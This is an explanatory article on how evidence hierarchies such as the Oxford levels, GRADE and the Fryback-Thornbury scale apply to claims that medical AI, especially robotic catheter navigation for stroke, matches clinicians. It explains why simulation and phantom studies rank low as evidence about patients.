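# Evidence hierarchies and claims that medical AI is non-inferior to clinicians: why simulation and phantom studies rank low

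## Comparing an AI system with clinicians: the claim and the kinds of study

An evidence hierarchy ranks medical studies by how well their design supports a claim about patients. Doctors and guideline writers use these rankings to decide whether to trust a new drug, test or device, and they now have to apply them to artificial intelligence (AI) software that reads scans, warns that a patient is deteriorating or moves a surgical instrument. Developers sometimes claim that such software is non-inferior to clinicians, which means roughly that it does the job no worse than they do. Whether a study can support that claim depends heavily on whether the researchers tested the software on a computer model, a plastic model or people.

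Catheter steering is a useful example of a task on which an AI system can be compared with clinicians. A catheter is a thin flexible tube that a doctor pushes through the blood vessels, usually along a thinner guidewire, from the groin or wrist to the place that needs treatment. In mechanical thrombectomy, the doctor steers it to a blocked artery in the brain and pulls or sucks out the clot that is causing a stroke. The doctor watches the instruments on live X-ray and can only push, pull and twist the ends that stick out of the patient. Few people can do this, and they work in few hospitals. *Siemens Healthineers Receives ARPA-H Funding to Develop Remote Endovascular Robotics* (Hodson, 2026) gives an estimate that only 12% of the 335,000 eligible stroke patients in the United States get the procedure each year. This shortage has led to interest in using a robot to move the instruments and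 a machine learning system to direct it. Such a system is software that learns from examples or by trial and error.

In a 2020 experiment by Chi and colleagues, an AI system drove a catheter through a silicone model of the aortic arch, the bend in the body's main artery above the heart, while a person handled the guidewire. The catheter reached one branch of the artery in 94.4% of runs and another in 88.9%, according to the results table in *Artificial intelligence in the autonomous navigation of endovascular interventions* (2023). A run to the first branch took about 52 seconds, compared with 6 seconds by hand. Newer systems have higher success rates. *Vision-Language Procedural Reasoning for Context-Aware Reward Modeling of Robotic Endovascular Guidewire Navigation* (Tian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that steered a guidewire through a phantom, a physical model of a body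 part, thirty times each in the arteries of the heart, the neck and the kidney. It reached its target 30, 29 and 30 times, while experts working by hand succeeded 28, 29 and 30 times. Tian and colleagues write that in the neck their system reached "the same level as expert manual operation", which is true for those runs on that phantom. Neither experiment involved a patient, so the question is what the results show about patients.

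### Works, no worse, better

"The system matches the experts" can mean several things, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

It may mean only that the system works, in the sense that it did what its builders set it to do. Showing this requires no comparison with a clinician. The usual measure in catheter research is the success rate. *A Position Statement on Endovascular Models and Effectiveness Metrics* (Robertshaw, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the number of successful attempts in a given number of evaluations. The 94.4% from the silicone arch is a claim of this sort.

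To claim that an AI system is no worse than clinicians, researchers must run it and a comparator (the method it is measured against) on the same task. They must also state how large a shortfall they would accept, because no experiment can show that two success rates are exactly equal. For a formal claim of non-inferiority, they set this amount before the study starts. To claim superiority, they need a difference in the system's favour that is too large to put down to chance.

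Each of these claims holds for a particular outcome. The system on the silicone arch reached its target, but it was about eight times slower than manual operation.

A machine that is no worse than a specialist can be good enough, because it could go to a hospital that has no specialist. For patients there, though, the realistic alternative may be a long ambulance ride or no thrombectomy. Hodson reports that more than half of Americans live over an hour from a clinic that can perform one. A machine somewhat worse than the best operators might still leave those patients better off, but testing that claim would require comparing it with the standard care where they live, which a bench comparison with experts does not do.

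Even in bench studies, the comparison depends on how the clinicians work and what equipment they use. In *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions*, Fischer, Robertshaw and colleagues (2026) had clinicians steer a guidewire through a phantom both by hand and from a control room through a robot. Either could serve as the clinician comparator, but only steering by hand resembles how these doctors normally work, and a system that matches clinicians using the robot may not match them working by hand. In *Toward AI Autonomous Navigation for Mechanical Thrombectomy*, Robertshaw, Fischer and colleagues (2026) used a straight catheter on their phantom, even for the difficult turn into the left neck artery. An expert who tried the set-up confirmed that a doctor treating a real patient would choose a catheter with a bent or curved tip. Outperforming an expert who had to use the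 straight catheter would therefore reveal little about how a system compares with experts using suitable equipment.

### AI that informs and AI that acts

The first clinical question about software that reads mammograms is whether its output is correct. Researchers check the output against a reference standard, the best available way of establishing the truth about a case, such as a biopsy or some years of follow-up. The software can miss a cancer or flag healthy tissue. In ordinary use, a radiologist reviews the output before it affects the woman's care, and may overrule it when it is wrong but also ignore it when it is right. How well the software reads alone and how well radiologists read with its help are therefore separate questions.

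When software steers a catheter, its errors affect the patient directly unless somebody stops it in time. Thrombectomy is already risky. Robertshaw, Barnes and colleagues put the rate of vessel perforation at 1%, of tears in the vessel's lining at 2%, and of clot fragments drifting further into the brain at 9%. As with any treatment, the clinical question is how patients treated with the software fare compared with patients treated another way.

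The distinction also limits which studies researchers can do. A stored scan stays the same whoever reads it, so they can give last year's mammograms to a program and to a panel of radiologists and compare the answers. They cannot do the same with a recorded catheter procedure, because every push changes where the wire lies and what the next push will do, and the recording shows only the results of the original operator's actions. To find out where a machine would have steered, researchers have to let it steer in a model or a body.

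Many systems fall in between. In the least automated AI mode that Fischer and colleagues tried, the software only showed arrows and dials beside the X-ray image, and the clinician did all the steering. In other modes, the software did the twisting while the clinician pushed, or the reverse, or it did both for as long as the clinician held down a red button. In the last mode, it worked alone. A brain tumour operation at a University College London hospital in May 2026 was near the least automated end of this range. TechSpot's *For the first time, AI guides surgeons through a brain tumor operation* (2026) describes an AI system guiding the surgeons, and Euronews' *World-first* (2026) reports that the aim was to save the patient's sight. With a system like this, researchers have to ask both whether the guidance was right and whether patients did better because of it.

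### Studies without patients

A simulation study takes place entirely inside a computer, or in silico. In *Toward Safe Autonomous Robotic Endovascular Interventions using World Models*, Robertshaw, Fischer and colleagues (2026) turned scans of fifteen sets of arteries into virtual vessels, trained their software on ten and tested it on the other five. The virtual vessels had rigid walls and no blood in them, but the researchers could measure the force at the tip of the wire throughout every run, which is hard to do outside a simulation. *Reinforcement learning for safe autonomous two-device navigation of cerebral vessels*, which covers the later stretch of the route from the neck into the brain, is also an in silico study.

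A phantom study runs the test on a physical model, in vitro. Fischer and colleagues printed a plastic model from a patient's scans and put it under an X-ray machine in a mock operating room. Thirteen people, ten of them specialists in this kind of procedure, took turns with the robot. Phantoms vary a good deal. *Sample-Efficient Learning with Online Expert Correction for Autonomous Catheter Steering* (2026) describes a silicone kidney artery filled with saline and imaged with an ordinary industrial camera instead of X-rays.

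Tissue (ex vivo) studies use organs outside a living body. In *Learning-based autonomous vascular guidewire navigation without human demonstration* (2022), Karstensen, Ritter and colleagues sent a guidewire through the veins of a pig's liver. Animal (in vivo) studies use living animals. In *Contrast-Free Autonomous Navigation of Untethered Endovascular Microrobots Using Single-Plane Fluoroscopy* (2026), a tiny magnetically driven robot moved forwards and backwards on its own in the largest vein of a rat's abdomen.

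Researchers tend to measure different things as they move from simulations to living bodies. In the position statement by Robertshaw, Barnes and colleagues, experts agreed on success rate, time, wrong turns and the force of the instrument on the vessel wall as the measures for simulations, phantoms and tissue. For living bodies, they chose how well blood flow returned and whether a vessel tore or bled. "Success" in simulations, phantoms and tissue means that the wire reached its target. The clot may still be there, and most phantoms never had one. According to *Artificial intelligence for vascular minimally invasive surgery*, most studies of autonomous catheter navigation so far have not been done in patients.

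### Studies with patients or their records

In a retrospective test, researchers run the software on stored records of patients whose outcomes they already know, and the results don't change anyone's care. A developer might take ten thousand old mammograms, have the program mark the suspicious ones, and check the marks against the cancers that doctors later found.

In a reader study, clinicians and the AI assess the same cases. For example, twenty radiologists and a program might each mark which of three hundred chest scans show a tumour. The comparison is direct, but the radiologists know that no patient is waiting for their answer, and they may not have the medical history they would have at work.

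A case series describes patients who received a treatment, one after another, with no comparison group. A hospital might report on the first thirty people whose surgeons operated with AI guidance. The London brain operation is a case report because it had only one patient. *Penumbra Releases Results of CAVT System Study for Stroke Patients* (Hodson, 2026) describes a larger, stricter case series in which doctors at 29 American centres treated 216 stroke patients with the same computer-assisted suction device. The announcement does not describe the device as AI. Because there was no second group of patients, the researchers compared the results with a goal they had set beforehand.

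A cohort study follows groups of people over time. When it studies a treatment, it usually compares people who got the treatment with people who did not, and the researchers do not decide who gets it. For example, researchers might compare deaths from sepsis in hospitals that bought an AI warning system with deaths in hospitals that did not.

A randomised trial assigns participants to groups by chance. The main example in medical AI is breast screening, where a large trial randomly assigned women to have their mammograms read by radiologists with AI support or in the usual way.

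In a systematic review, researchers find, appraise and combine all the studies on a question, using a method they state in advance. The 2023 review that lists the silicone-arch results is a systematic review of autonomous catheter navigation.

### Bias, confounding and chance

Any of these studies can give a wrong answer, and more data cures only some of the causes.

Bias is an error that pushes a result in one direction, and repeating the experiment does not remove it. In the phantom experiments of both *Toward Safe Autonomous Robotic Endovascular Interventions* and *Toward AI Autonomous Navigation for Mechanical Thrombectomy*, the phantom copied an anatomy on which the software had already trained, an advantage it would not have with a new patient. Bias can also favour the humans. Fischer and colleagues shuffled the order in which participants tried the robotic modes, but always put steering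 by hand last, when everyone had already practised on that phantom. Participants may also have been tired by then, which would bias the result the other way. The same study compared times only among runs that reached the target. This is common and understandable, since a failed run has no arrival time, but a system that often fails to reach the target can still appear fast.

Confounding occurs when the groups differ in something else that also affects the outcome. Hospitals that buy an AI warning system may be richer and better staffed, and their patients might survive more often with or without it. If doctors gave a catheter robot the straight arteries and kept the twisted ones, the robot would get better results even if it steered no better than they did. Researchers can adjust for differences they know about and have measured. Random assignment also addresses unknown or unmeasured differences,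 because chance spreads them over both groups, though in a small trial it may spread them unevenly.

Comparisons between laboratories have much the same problem. Fischer and colleagues stopped a run after four minutes. The limit on the phantom was five minutes in *Toward Safe Autonomous Robotic Endovascular Interventions* and about eleven in *Toward AI Autonomous Navigation for Mechanical Thrombectomy*. A system that needs four and a half minutes to reach the target would fail under the first limit and succeed under the other two, so the success rates do not measure quite the same thing.

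The remaining source of error is chance, which more data does reduce. A confidence interval measures how uncertain a result is because of chance. If researchers repeated an experiment many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. The system of Tian and colleagues reached the neck artery in 29 of 30 runs, or 97%. If the runs are independent, the 95% interval is about 83% to just under 100%. With 290 successes in 300 runs, the rate would be the same but the interval would narrow to roughly 94% to 98%. Five successes in five runs would give an interval from 48% to 100%.

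The experts also scored 29 out of 30 in the neck, so the observed difference is zero. By a standard calculation, its 95% interval runs from about 14 percentage points in the machine's favour to about 14 points against it. Identical scores in thirty runs each are therefore compatible with a machine that fails noticeably more often than the experts do. More runs would narrow the interval, but only for the same phantom, because the calculation accounts for chance variation between runs and not for how a living artery differs from a model.

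## The Oxford levels of evidence and how they apply to medical AI

The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine publishes levels of evidence for doctors. Reviewers of medical AI often use them to judge how far a study, such as a phantom experiment, supports a claim about patients.

A Canadian task force on routine health checks had published such a ranking in 1979, but the early schemes dealt mainly with treatments. In November 1998 a team began writing one that would also cover diagnosis and prognosis, and the centre released it in September 2000 for the handbook *Evidence-Based On Call*. Jeremy Howick, a philosopher of medicine, updated it in March 2009. That December he and his colleagues met in Oxford, voted on what needed changing and started work on the current version, *The Oxford 2011 Levels of Evidence* (Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, 2011). They reduced the ten ranks,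 which ran from 1a to 5, to five and gave screening its own row.

The Oxford Centre explains the purpose of the levels by comparing them to five cardboard boxes, each holding one kind of evidence. A doctor who has a few minutes, or a few hours at most, to find out whether a treatment works should open the box of systematic reviews first. If it is empty, the doctor goes on to randomised trials, then cohort studies, case series and finally mechanistic reasoning. In January 2010, a search of PubMed, a large index of medical papers, for atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and the blood thinner warfarin returned 2,175 articles. Only seven of them came up under the index term for random allocation, which is few enough for a busy doctor to look at.

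The levels guide readers to where the best evidence is likely to be. The centre warns that they don't definitively judge the quality of evidence or make recommendations. A doctor who has found good evidence still has to ask whether the patient resembles the people in the studies, whether the benefit outweighs the harm and whether another treatment would be better.

### The 2011 table

The 2011 version covers seven clinical questions. Three of them come up most often with medical AI.

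| Level | Is this test accurate? | Does this treatment help? | Is this screening test worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Systematic review of cross-sectional studies with blinding and a consistent reference standard | Systematic review of randomised trials, or an n-of-1 trial | Systematic review of randomised trials |
| 2 | Single cross-sectional study with blinding and a consistent reference standard | Single randomised trial, or an observational study with a dramatic effect | Single randomised trial |
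| 3 | Study of non-consecutive patients, or without a consistent reference standard | Cohort study with a comparison group but no random assignment | Cohort study with a comparison group but no random assignment |
| 4 | Case-control study, or a poor or non-independent reference standard | Case series, case-control study or comparison with past patients | Case series, case-control study or comparison with past patients |
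| 5 | Mechanism-based reasoning | Mechanism-based reasoning | Mechanism-based reasoning |

In a cross-sectional study of accuracy, researchers take a group of patients who might have a disease and give all of them both the new test and the reference standard. Blinding means that whoever reads one result does not know the other. Patients are consecutive if the researchers include every eligible person in order of arrival, which prevents them from leaving out difficult cases. A case-control study starts with people who clearly have the disease and people who clearly do not. This tends to make a test look more accurate than it would be in a real clinic, where many patients fall somewhere in between. A reference standard is non-independent if the test being studied helps determine the diagnosis, for example if the radiologists who decided the true diagnosis had already seen the AI's marks on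 the scan.

In an n-of-1 trial, a single patient receives the treatment and the alternative in turn, in random order. The Oxford Centre has clarified that one such trial counts as Level 1 without a systematic review. The method can work for a daily pill but not for clot removal, because the same clot can't be removed twice.

These are starting levels. Reviewers may lower a study's level because of poor quality, an imprecise result, disagreement with other studies or a very small effect. They may also lower it for indirectness, a mismatch between the patients, intervention, comparator or outcomes in the study and those in the question. A trial of an AI system in large teaching hospitals might drop a level as evidence about a small rural hospital. Reviewers may raise a study's level if the effect is large. GRADE, a more elaborate system for guideline writers, has similar adjustments.

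### The rank depends on the question

A study's level depends on the question it is used to answer. Suppose researchers run a program on the mammograms of 5,000 consecutive women at a clinic, then follow all of them for two years to see who turns out to have cancer. The doctors who make the diagnoses never see the program's output. This study is Level 2 evidence of the program's accuracy. It doesn't show whether women do better when a clinic uses the program, because the program played no part in anyone's care. An argument that they would, because finding cancers earlier ought to help, is mechanism-based reasoning, which is Level 5.

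Blood clots in the lungs illustrate the gap between accuracy and benefit. *Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?* (Miao, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for unsuspected clots on routine scans of cancer patients. In a study of more than 3,000 patients, it found the clots in 36 of the 37 patients who had them and raised 68 false alarms. In another study, of more than 13,000 scans, only 10% of the patients in whom AI had found a clot had symptoms. It is unclear whether those without symptoms should take blood thinners, which can cause dangerous bleeding, and even a perfectly accurate program would not settle that question.

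For questions about treatment or screening, a single randomised trial is Level 2 evidence, and Level 1 normally requires a systematic review of several. The large trial of AI-supported breast screening therefore starts at Level 2, however many women took part. The study of 216 stroke patients whose doctors used a computer-assisted suction device had no comparison group, so it provides Level 4 evidence on whether the device helps.

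The table has no row for whether a new method is at least as good as the old one. The nearest row is "Does this intervention help?", which anyone assessing a claim of non-inferiority has to read as "Does it help as much as clinicians do?" The Oxford Centre concedes that doctors really want to know which available treatment has the best balance of benefit and harm, but Howick and his colleagues left that question out because studies that could answer it were rare. The omission matters for a catheter robot because a trial that compared the robot with no thrombectomy could reach Level 2 for treatment benefit without showing whether a specialist would have done better.

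The Oxford table has separate rows for common and rare harms. As a rule of thumb, the centre counts a harm as common if it affects more than 20% of participants. By that rule, vessel perforation (1% of thrombectomies) and clot fragments that drift further into the brain (9%) are rare. A trial large enough to compare how often two methods clear the artery may be far too small to compare how often they perforate it.

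### Where simulations and phantoms fall

Simulations, phantoms and animal experiments do not appear in the 2011 table. Levels 1 to 4 are all studies of people, so a bench study can count only at Level 5, as support for mechanism-based reasoning, which means inferring that an intervention will help patients from knowledge of how it works. For example, a phantom experiment might show that a catheter system's software can steer a wire through a silicone artery. A reader would still have to assume that a living artery has much the same shape, infer that the software can steer through it too, and then infer that the software's patients will do as well as a specialist's.

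The older version, *Levels of Evidence (March 2009)* (Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, 2009), is more explicit about bench work. Its lowest level, Level 5, includes expert opinion "based on physiology, bench research or 'first principles'". Taken literally, this ranks the expert's opinion rather than the bench research behind it. Neither version gives the experiment its own rank.

An essay on the website of the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine argues that mechanism-based reasoning should sit outside the levels, because listing it beside trials and case series is a category error. Level 5 could then become a label for information that people wrongly treat as evidence. The essay gives the example of a laboratory finding that a drug blocks a certain liver enzyme. The finding suggests that the drug will interact with other drugs that the enzyme breaks down, but researchers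 still have to test this in living people. Laboratory models, animal experiments and computer simulations can all be good evidence of a mechanism, and a trial is more likely to succeed when the mechanism behind it is well supported. On this view, a good phantom result is a reason to run a trial.

For a claim about patients, it makes little practical difference whether bench studies count as the lowest level of evidence or fall outside the levels, because adding more of them does not raise the rank in either case. In the 2011 table, the footnote that lets reviewers move a study up for a large effect applies to Levels 1 to 4 but not to Level 5, so a phantom study in which a system reached its target in all 1,000 runs would not move up. Combining phantom studies in a systematic review would not help either, because a systematic review is Level 1 evidence for treatment only if it covers randomised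 trials.

### How reviews of medical AI use the levels

Researchers test most medical AI on stored records, which the levels don't fit neatly, and reviewers also make mistakes with the levels. *Prediction and diagnosis of depression using machine learning* (Nickson, Meyer and colleagues, 2023) graded 19 studies of software that looks for depression in health records. Its methods section describes the scale as running from 1 to 5, "lowest to highest", while its results section correctly gives the opposite order. The review put 11 studies at Level 3 and eight at Level 4, so a reader who relied on the methods section would think the eight weaker studies were the stronger ones.

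Nickson and colleagues also mix up the questions in the Oxford table. They write that randomised trials could have lifted these studies to Level 2, but they were grading the studies as diagnostic tests, and Level 2 for accuracy is a blinded cross-sectional study with a consistent reference standard. A randomised trial would show whether patients benefit from the software, which the table grades in a different row. They also put at least three case-control studies at Level 3, although these belong at Level 4 in the accuracy row, and put several cohort studies at Level 4. A weak reference standard might explain why the cohort studies ranked low, since some of them counted a prescription for antidepressants as depression, but it would not explain why the case-control studies ranked higher.

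Another common error is to mix the two versions of the table. *Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Imaging-Based Assessment of Pelvic Organ Prolapse* (Botoncea, Molnar and colleagues, 2025) reports using the 2011 levels but gives randomised trials as an example of Level 1, which fits the 2009 version, where a single good trial was 1b. *Sensory Abnormalities and Pain in the Donor Sites* (2026), a surgical review unrelated to AI, cites the 2011 version but lists ranks such as 1a and 2b, which exist only in the older one. Anyone who sees "Level 1" in a review therefore has to check which version the reviewers actually used.

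Botoncea and colleagues also put two of their eight studies at Level 2, although nobody had tested any of the eight systems on data from outside the study that produced it. This may not break the 2011 rules, since they do not require an outside test. The 2009 version is better here because it has entries for clinical decision rules, which are algorithms or scoring systems that produce a diagnosis or a prognosis. Most diagnostic AI fits that description. A rule that researchers have tested only on a held-back part of the data they built it from ranks as 2b for accuracy. It moves up to 1b after a test within one clinical centre and to 1a after such tests in different centres. Howick and his colleagues dropped these entries when they simplified the table.

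Without such distinctions, very different studies end up at the same level. *Who Is the Surgeon Now* (Yapıcı, 2026) sorted 73 papers on AI in orthopaedics by what it calls traditional surgical levels of evidence. Level III held 48 of them and included tests of models on stored data. Only 12 papers reported a test at another institution or in a geographically separate group of patients. Only six checked calibration, which is good if, for example, about 20 in 100 patients given a 20% risk of a complication go on to have it.

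Yapıcı admits that levels of this kind miss poor calibration, overfitting (the model has learned quirks of its training data) and data leakage (information about the test cases has slipped into the training). One paper in the review concerns software that seemed to detect hip fractures on X-rays but relied partly on clues about the patient and the hospital. When researchers balanced those clues between people with and without fractures, the software's performance fell towards chance. A reviewer who went by study design alone could give the software's impressive first test the same level as a sound study.

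Miao and colleagues tried to solve the problem by rewriting the levels for AI. In their version, Level I is for prospective multicentre trials or meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of others), and Level II is for prospective studies at a single centre. Retrospective studies are Level III if they have more than 500 participants and Level IV if they have fewer. Level V explicitly covers preclinical development, so phantom work stays at the bottom. But the definitions no longer include random assignment, and the 500-participant threshold ranks larger retrospective studies higher even though size does not reduce bias. For example, a program that has learned to recognise a hospital's scanner instead of a disease will be as wrong on 5,000 scans from that hospital as on 400.

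Of these reviews, *Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the 2011 table most carefully. Hu and colleagues chose which of the table's questions applied to a study before assigning its level. The makers of some liver programs describe them as screening tools, but the studies measured only the programs' accuracy. Hu and colleagues graded these studies under diagnosis, because the screening row is about whether early detection improves outcomes. They graded a paper conservatively if it did not report whether the patients were consecutive or the readers blinded. They also state that the levels do not replace an assessment of each study's risk of bias.

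Even so, all 19 imaging studies in their table were rated Level 3. One had 120 patients, and another had more than 12,000 from 18 hospitals, some of whom the researchers had followed prospectively. To tell such studies apart, Hu and colleagues added a five-step scale for how close a program is to proven clinical use. Unlike the Oxford levels, this scale puts the strongest evidence at step 5, which requires a demonstrated benefit to patients or health systems, and none of the programs they rated on this scale reached it.

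*How to apply evidence-based practice to the use of artificial intelligence* (2023), a guide for radiologists, sensibly has readers establish that a study is valid before they look up its level of evidence. The guide's example includes only AI studies with a test on external data.

### The argument for ranking by design

The Oxford levels rank studies by design because bias and confounding can make a useless treatment look effective, and some designs are less prone to them than others. A study's design is therefore a fair guide to how far a doctor should trust its result.

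Fiorentino and Dammann, in *Evidence, Illness, and Causation*, trace evidence-based medicine to the belief that clinical experience and knowledge of biology often mislead doctors who do not check them against systematic observation of patients. But even an unbiased result can be wrong for the patient at hand. Fiorentino and Dammann list five things to check when a treatment and an outcome go together: how strong the association is, whether chance could explain it, whether the treatment came first, whether confounding or bias could explain it, and how closely the people and conditions studied match those in the claim. A study's design helps a good deal in judging timing and confounding, but very little in judging how well the study matches the claim.

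The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has raised this objection against randomised trials in particular. A trial can show that a treatment worked for its participants without showing that it will work elsewhere. The concern is greater with AI, since the same software may have to work with a different scanner or catheter at the next hospital. Defenders of the Oxford levels can fairly reply that reviewers may lower a study's rank for indirectness, but the final rank then no longer depends on the study's design alone.

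The idea that design limits bias also has critics. Even random assignment can, by chance, put the sicker patients in a trial into the same group. John Worrall, a philosopher of science, has argued on these grounds that randomisation deserves less authority than doctors give it, and Fiorentino and Dammann cite him as questioning whether evidence can be ranked by its source. The usual reply is that the confidence interval already allows for chance imbalance and narrows as the trial grows, whereas confounding in an observational study does not shrink with size. This reply seems right for large trials.

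Randomisation does not prevent bias that enters later, though. The staff in a trial of a catheter robot would know which patients the robot had treated and might watch them more closely for complications. Patients may also drop out, so in 2009 the Oxford Centre lowered a trial from 1b to 2b if it had followed up fewer than 80% of its participants.

Judging how far to trust a study by its design is the weakest part of the argument, because it assumes that good and bad studies of the same design differ too little to matter. The Oxford Centre itself gives a counterexample, in which an organisation with a possible bias publishes a systematic review that leaves out relevant studies and finds that a treatment works. A large, careful randomised trial then finds no benefit, or even harm, but a doctor who stopped at Level 1 would believe the review.

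Howick and his colleagues considered splitting the levels into ten or twenty to separate good reviews from bad ones. They decided against it because a doctor could not use such a table in a few minutes, and there would still be exceptions. They relied on judgement instead, but warned that all hierarchies "encourage people to stop using judgment". Jacob Stegenga, another philosopher, thinks the problems are too fundamental for judgement to fix and that medicine should give up evidence hierarchies altogether.

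A study with a low-ranking design can also sometimes settle a question. If everyone with a disease died before a drug existed and some patients now survive on it, nobody needs a trial to know that the drug works. The 2009 version places such "all or none" results at Level 1c, and the 2011 version places an observational study with a dramatic effect at Level 2 for treatment. Non-inferiority claims cannot be established this way, because a new method that does about as well as the old one has no dramatic effect, and a bias of a few percentage points could hide that it is worse. The case for ranking studies by design is therefore stronger here than in medicine generally.

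How much the philosophers' objections matter also depends on how people use the levels. Readers who use the table to decide where to look first only need it to be right most of the time, and the Oxford Centre points to research in which simple rules of thumb did as well as complicated ones. The objections apply fully when reviewers treat a level as a grade for quality, because studies with the same grade would then have to deserve about the same trust. Nickson and colleagues use the levels this way when they describe their Level 3s and 4s as "a moderate level of performance".

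This dispute helps phantom studies very little. Cartwright and Worrall give reasons to rank randomised trials and other studies of patients closer together, but a phantom experiment has no patient outcomes to observe. Phantom studies might benefit from the criticism that hierarchies undervalue evidence of mechanisms, which Fiorentino and Dammann attribute to Clarke, Gillies and colleagues.

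## Rankings made for diagnostic tests, surgery and medical devices

The Oxford levels are one of many ways to rank medical evidence. According to *Guidelines for guideline developers*, a 2002 review found more than 60 grading systems. A few matter for medical AI because their makers designed them for particular cases, such as scans that doctors have to interpret, operations that surgeons change as they learn, and devices that manufacturers want to sell.

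### GRADE

Writers of guidelines and systematic reviews use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to state how certain they are about a treatment's effect. For each outcome, they assess all the relevant studies together and rate the certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. The same trial can receive different ratings for different outcomes. For example, if the staff in a trial of a catheter robot knew which patients the robot had treated, this could bias how they scored disability but hardly how they counted deaths.

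In *Core GRADE 4*, Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) start randomised trials at high certainty and non-randomised studies at low certainty because of confounding. Case series, such as the study of 216 stroke patients and a suction device, also start at low but almost always drop to very low. Systematic reviews have no rank, because they are how reviewers gather the evidence they then rate. This largely avoids the problem in the Oxford ranking of a biased review outranking a good trial.

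Reviewers can then lower the rating for five reasons: a high risk of bias in the studies, results that disagree (inconsistency), a poor match between the studies and the question (indirectness), too few patients or events to estimate the effect precisely (imprecision), and the possible failure of researchers to publish unfavourable results (publication bias). Guyatt and colleagues suspect publication bias when the evidence consists of small studies paid for by industry.

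Rating a study's risk of bias still takes judgement. Some teams call a study high-risk if it has one serious flaw, while others require two or three. Guyatt and colleagues accept a threshold of one or two flaws but find a higher one questionable. They also admit that nobody knows how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias.

They also describe an exception that looks useful for catheter systems. A study without a comparison group can give high certainty about a harm that only treated patients can suffer. Among more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, 0.85 per 1,000 were hospitalized with a perforated bowel within 30 days. This hardly ever happens to people who have not had the procedure, so a control group would have added little. A large study of patients treated by a robot could establish how often the robot perforates a vessel. But it would not show whether the robot does so more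 often than a specialist, because a specialist's patients can suffer the same injury.

Diagnostic accuracy studies start with a different certainty rating. In *Identifying children exposed to maltreatment*, the reviewers started cross-sectional accuracy studies at high certainty, then lowered the rating for the same five reasons.

### How GRADE users judge indirectness

Reviewers judge indirectness by specifying the population, intervention, comparator and outcome they care about and checking how far the studies differ on each. For a catheter robot, these might be adults with a blocked brain artery, the robot with its current software, thrombectomy by a specialist, and disability after three months. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) advises lowering the rating only if a difference is likely to change the size of the effect.

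Most treatments are thought to have similar relative effects in different groups of patients, so evidence from one group can usually be applied to another. That is a reasonable rule for drugs, but reviewers should be slower to apply it to AI, since software can fail on patients who differ from those in its training data.

Differences in the intervention matter more often, and devices pose a special problem because they keep changing. Continuous glucose monitors for diabetes once lasted a few days and now last weeks or months, and some control an insulin pump. Guideline writers have had to either exclude studies of older monitors or trust those studies less. AI software can change faster than glucose monitors, so a trial of last year's version may be indirect evidence about this year's.

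Guyatt and colleagues see a substantial risk of indirectness in the comparator when researchers test a new intervention and an effective one already exists. Seven of 49 trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, began enrolling patients into a control group after another trial had shown that a better treatment existed. Eight trials of newer antipsychotics compared them with haloperidol at well above the recommended dose, which made the newer drugs look less toxic. Making an expert steer a straight catheter into a sharply angled artery puts the comparator at a similar disadvantage.

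The most common problem is with the outcome, because studies often measure a surrogate instead of the outcome of interest. One group of reviewers asked whether opening a narrowed heart valve through a catheter or by surgery leaves patients with fewer symptoms in the long run. The six trials they found, with 458 patients, measured only the area of the valve opening. The reviewers rated the certainty about symptoms as very low, partly for this reason and partly because the results were imprecise and inconsistent.

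A surrogate outcome that poorly predicts the real one can lower the evidence rating by two levels instead of one. In kidney disease, for example, blood calcium and phosphate predict fractures less well than bone density does. A wire reaching its target in a plastic artery seems to be a poor predictor of whether a stroke patient will walk again.

GRADE has no starting level for a phantom study. Guyatt and colleagues tell reviewers to look for indirect evidence when direct evidence is missing, since evidence of very low certainty is better than none. But they mostly mean evidence from other patients, such as adults when the question is about children. A reviewer who applied GRADE to a phantom study would have to lower the rating for both population and outcome, and would almost certainly rate the certainty of the evidence very low.

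Laboratory evidence can carry more weight when it counts against a treatment. In 2020 and 2021, randomised trials showed that certain antibodies reduced deaths from covid-19. Laboratory tests then showed that the antibodies neutralised the omicron variant much less effectively. A World Health Organization panel decided that the trials had become very indirect evidence and strongly recommended against the antibodies. By the same reasoning, if a catheter system did well in a trial and an updated version then kept failing on a phantom, doctors would have good reason to refuse the update.

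### The Fryback and Thornbury scale

Dennis Fryback and John Thornbury set out a six-level scale for medical imaging in *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (1991). The levels depend on what researchers measured, not on how they designed the study. Level 1 is technical quality and Level 6 is benefit to society, so the numbers run in the opposite direction to the Oxford levels. Success at each level is necessary for success at the next but does not guarantee it. For example, an accurate program will not improve diagnoses if radiologists ignore it.

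Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), working in the Netherlands, used an adapted version in *Artificial intelligence in radiology* to survey 100 AI products on sale to radiologists in Europe. All had a CE mark, the certification that a medical device needs for sale in the European Union. The researchers found no peer-reviewed evidence for 64 of the products, evidence only at Levels 1 and 2 for 18, and evidence at Level 3 or higher for the other 18.

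Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, repeated the survey for 173 products, using papers published up to March 2023. Of these products, 34% had no peer-reviewed evidence, 35% had evidence only at Levels 1 and 2, and 31% had evidence at Levels 3 to 6. The update sorts products only into these three groups, but it gives the levels of each new paper. The percentages in the table below add up to more than 100 because some papers covered several levels.

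| Level | What researchers try to show | Typical measure | Share of the 421 new papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical | The software works and could be used in a clinic | Error rate, reproducibility | 30% |
| 2. Diagnostic accuracy | The software gives the right answer on its own | Share of sick people it flags and of healthy people it clears | 57% |
| 3. Diagnostic thinking | The software improves or changes the doctor's diagnosis | Radiologists' performance with and without AI | 16% |
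| 4. Treatment decisions | Doctors manage patients differently because of it | Changes in treatment or follow-up scans | 7% |
| 5. Patient outcome | Patients do better | Survival, illness, quality of life | 2% |
| 6. Society | The benefit is worth the cost | Cost per year of healthy life gained | 2% |

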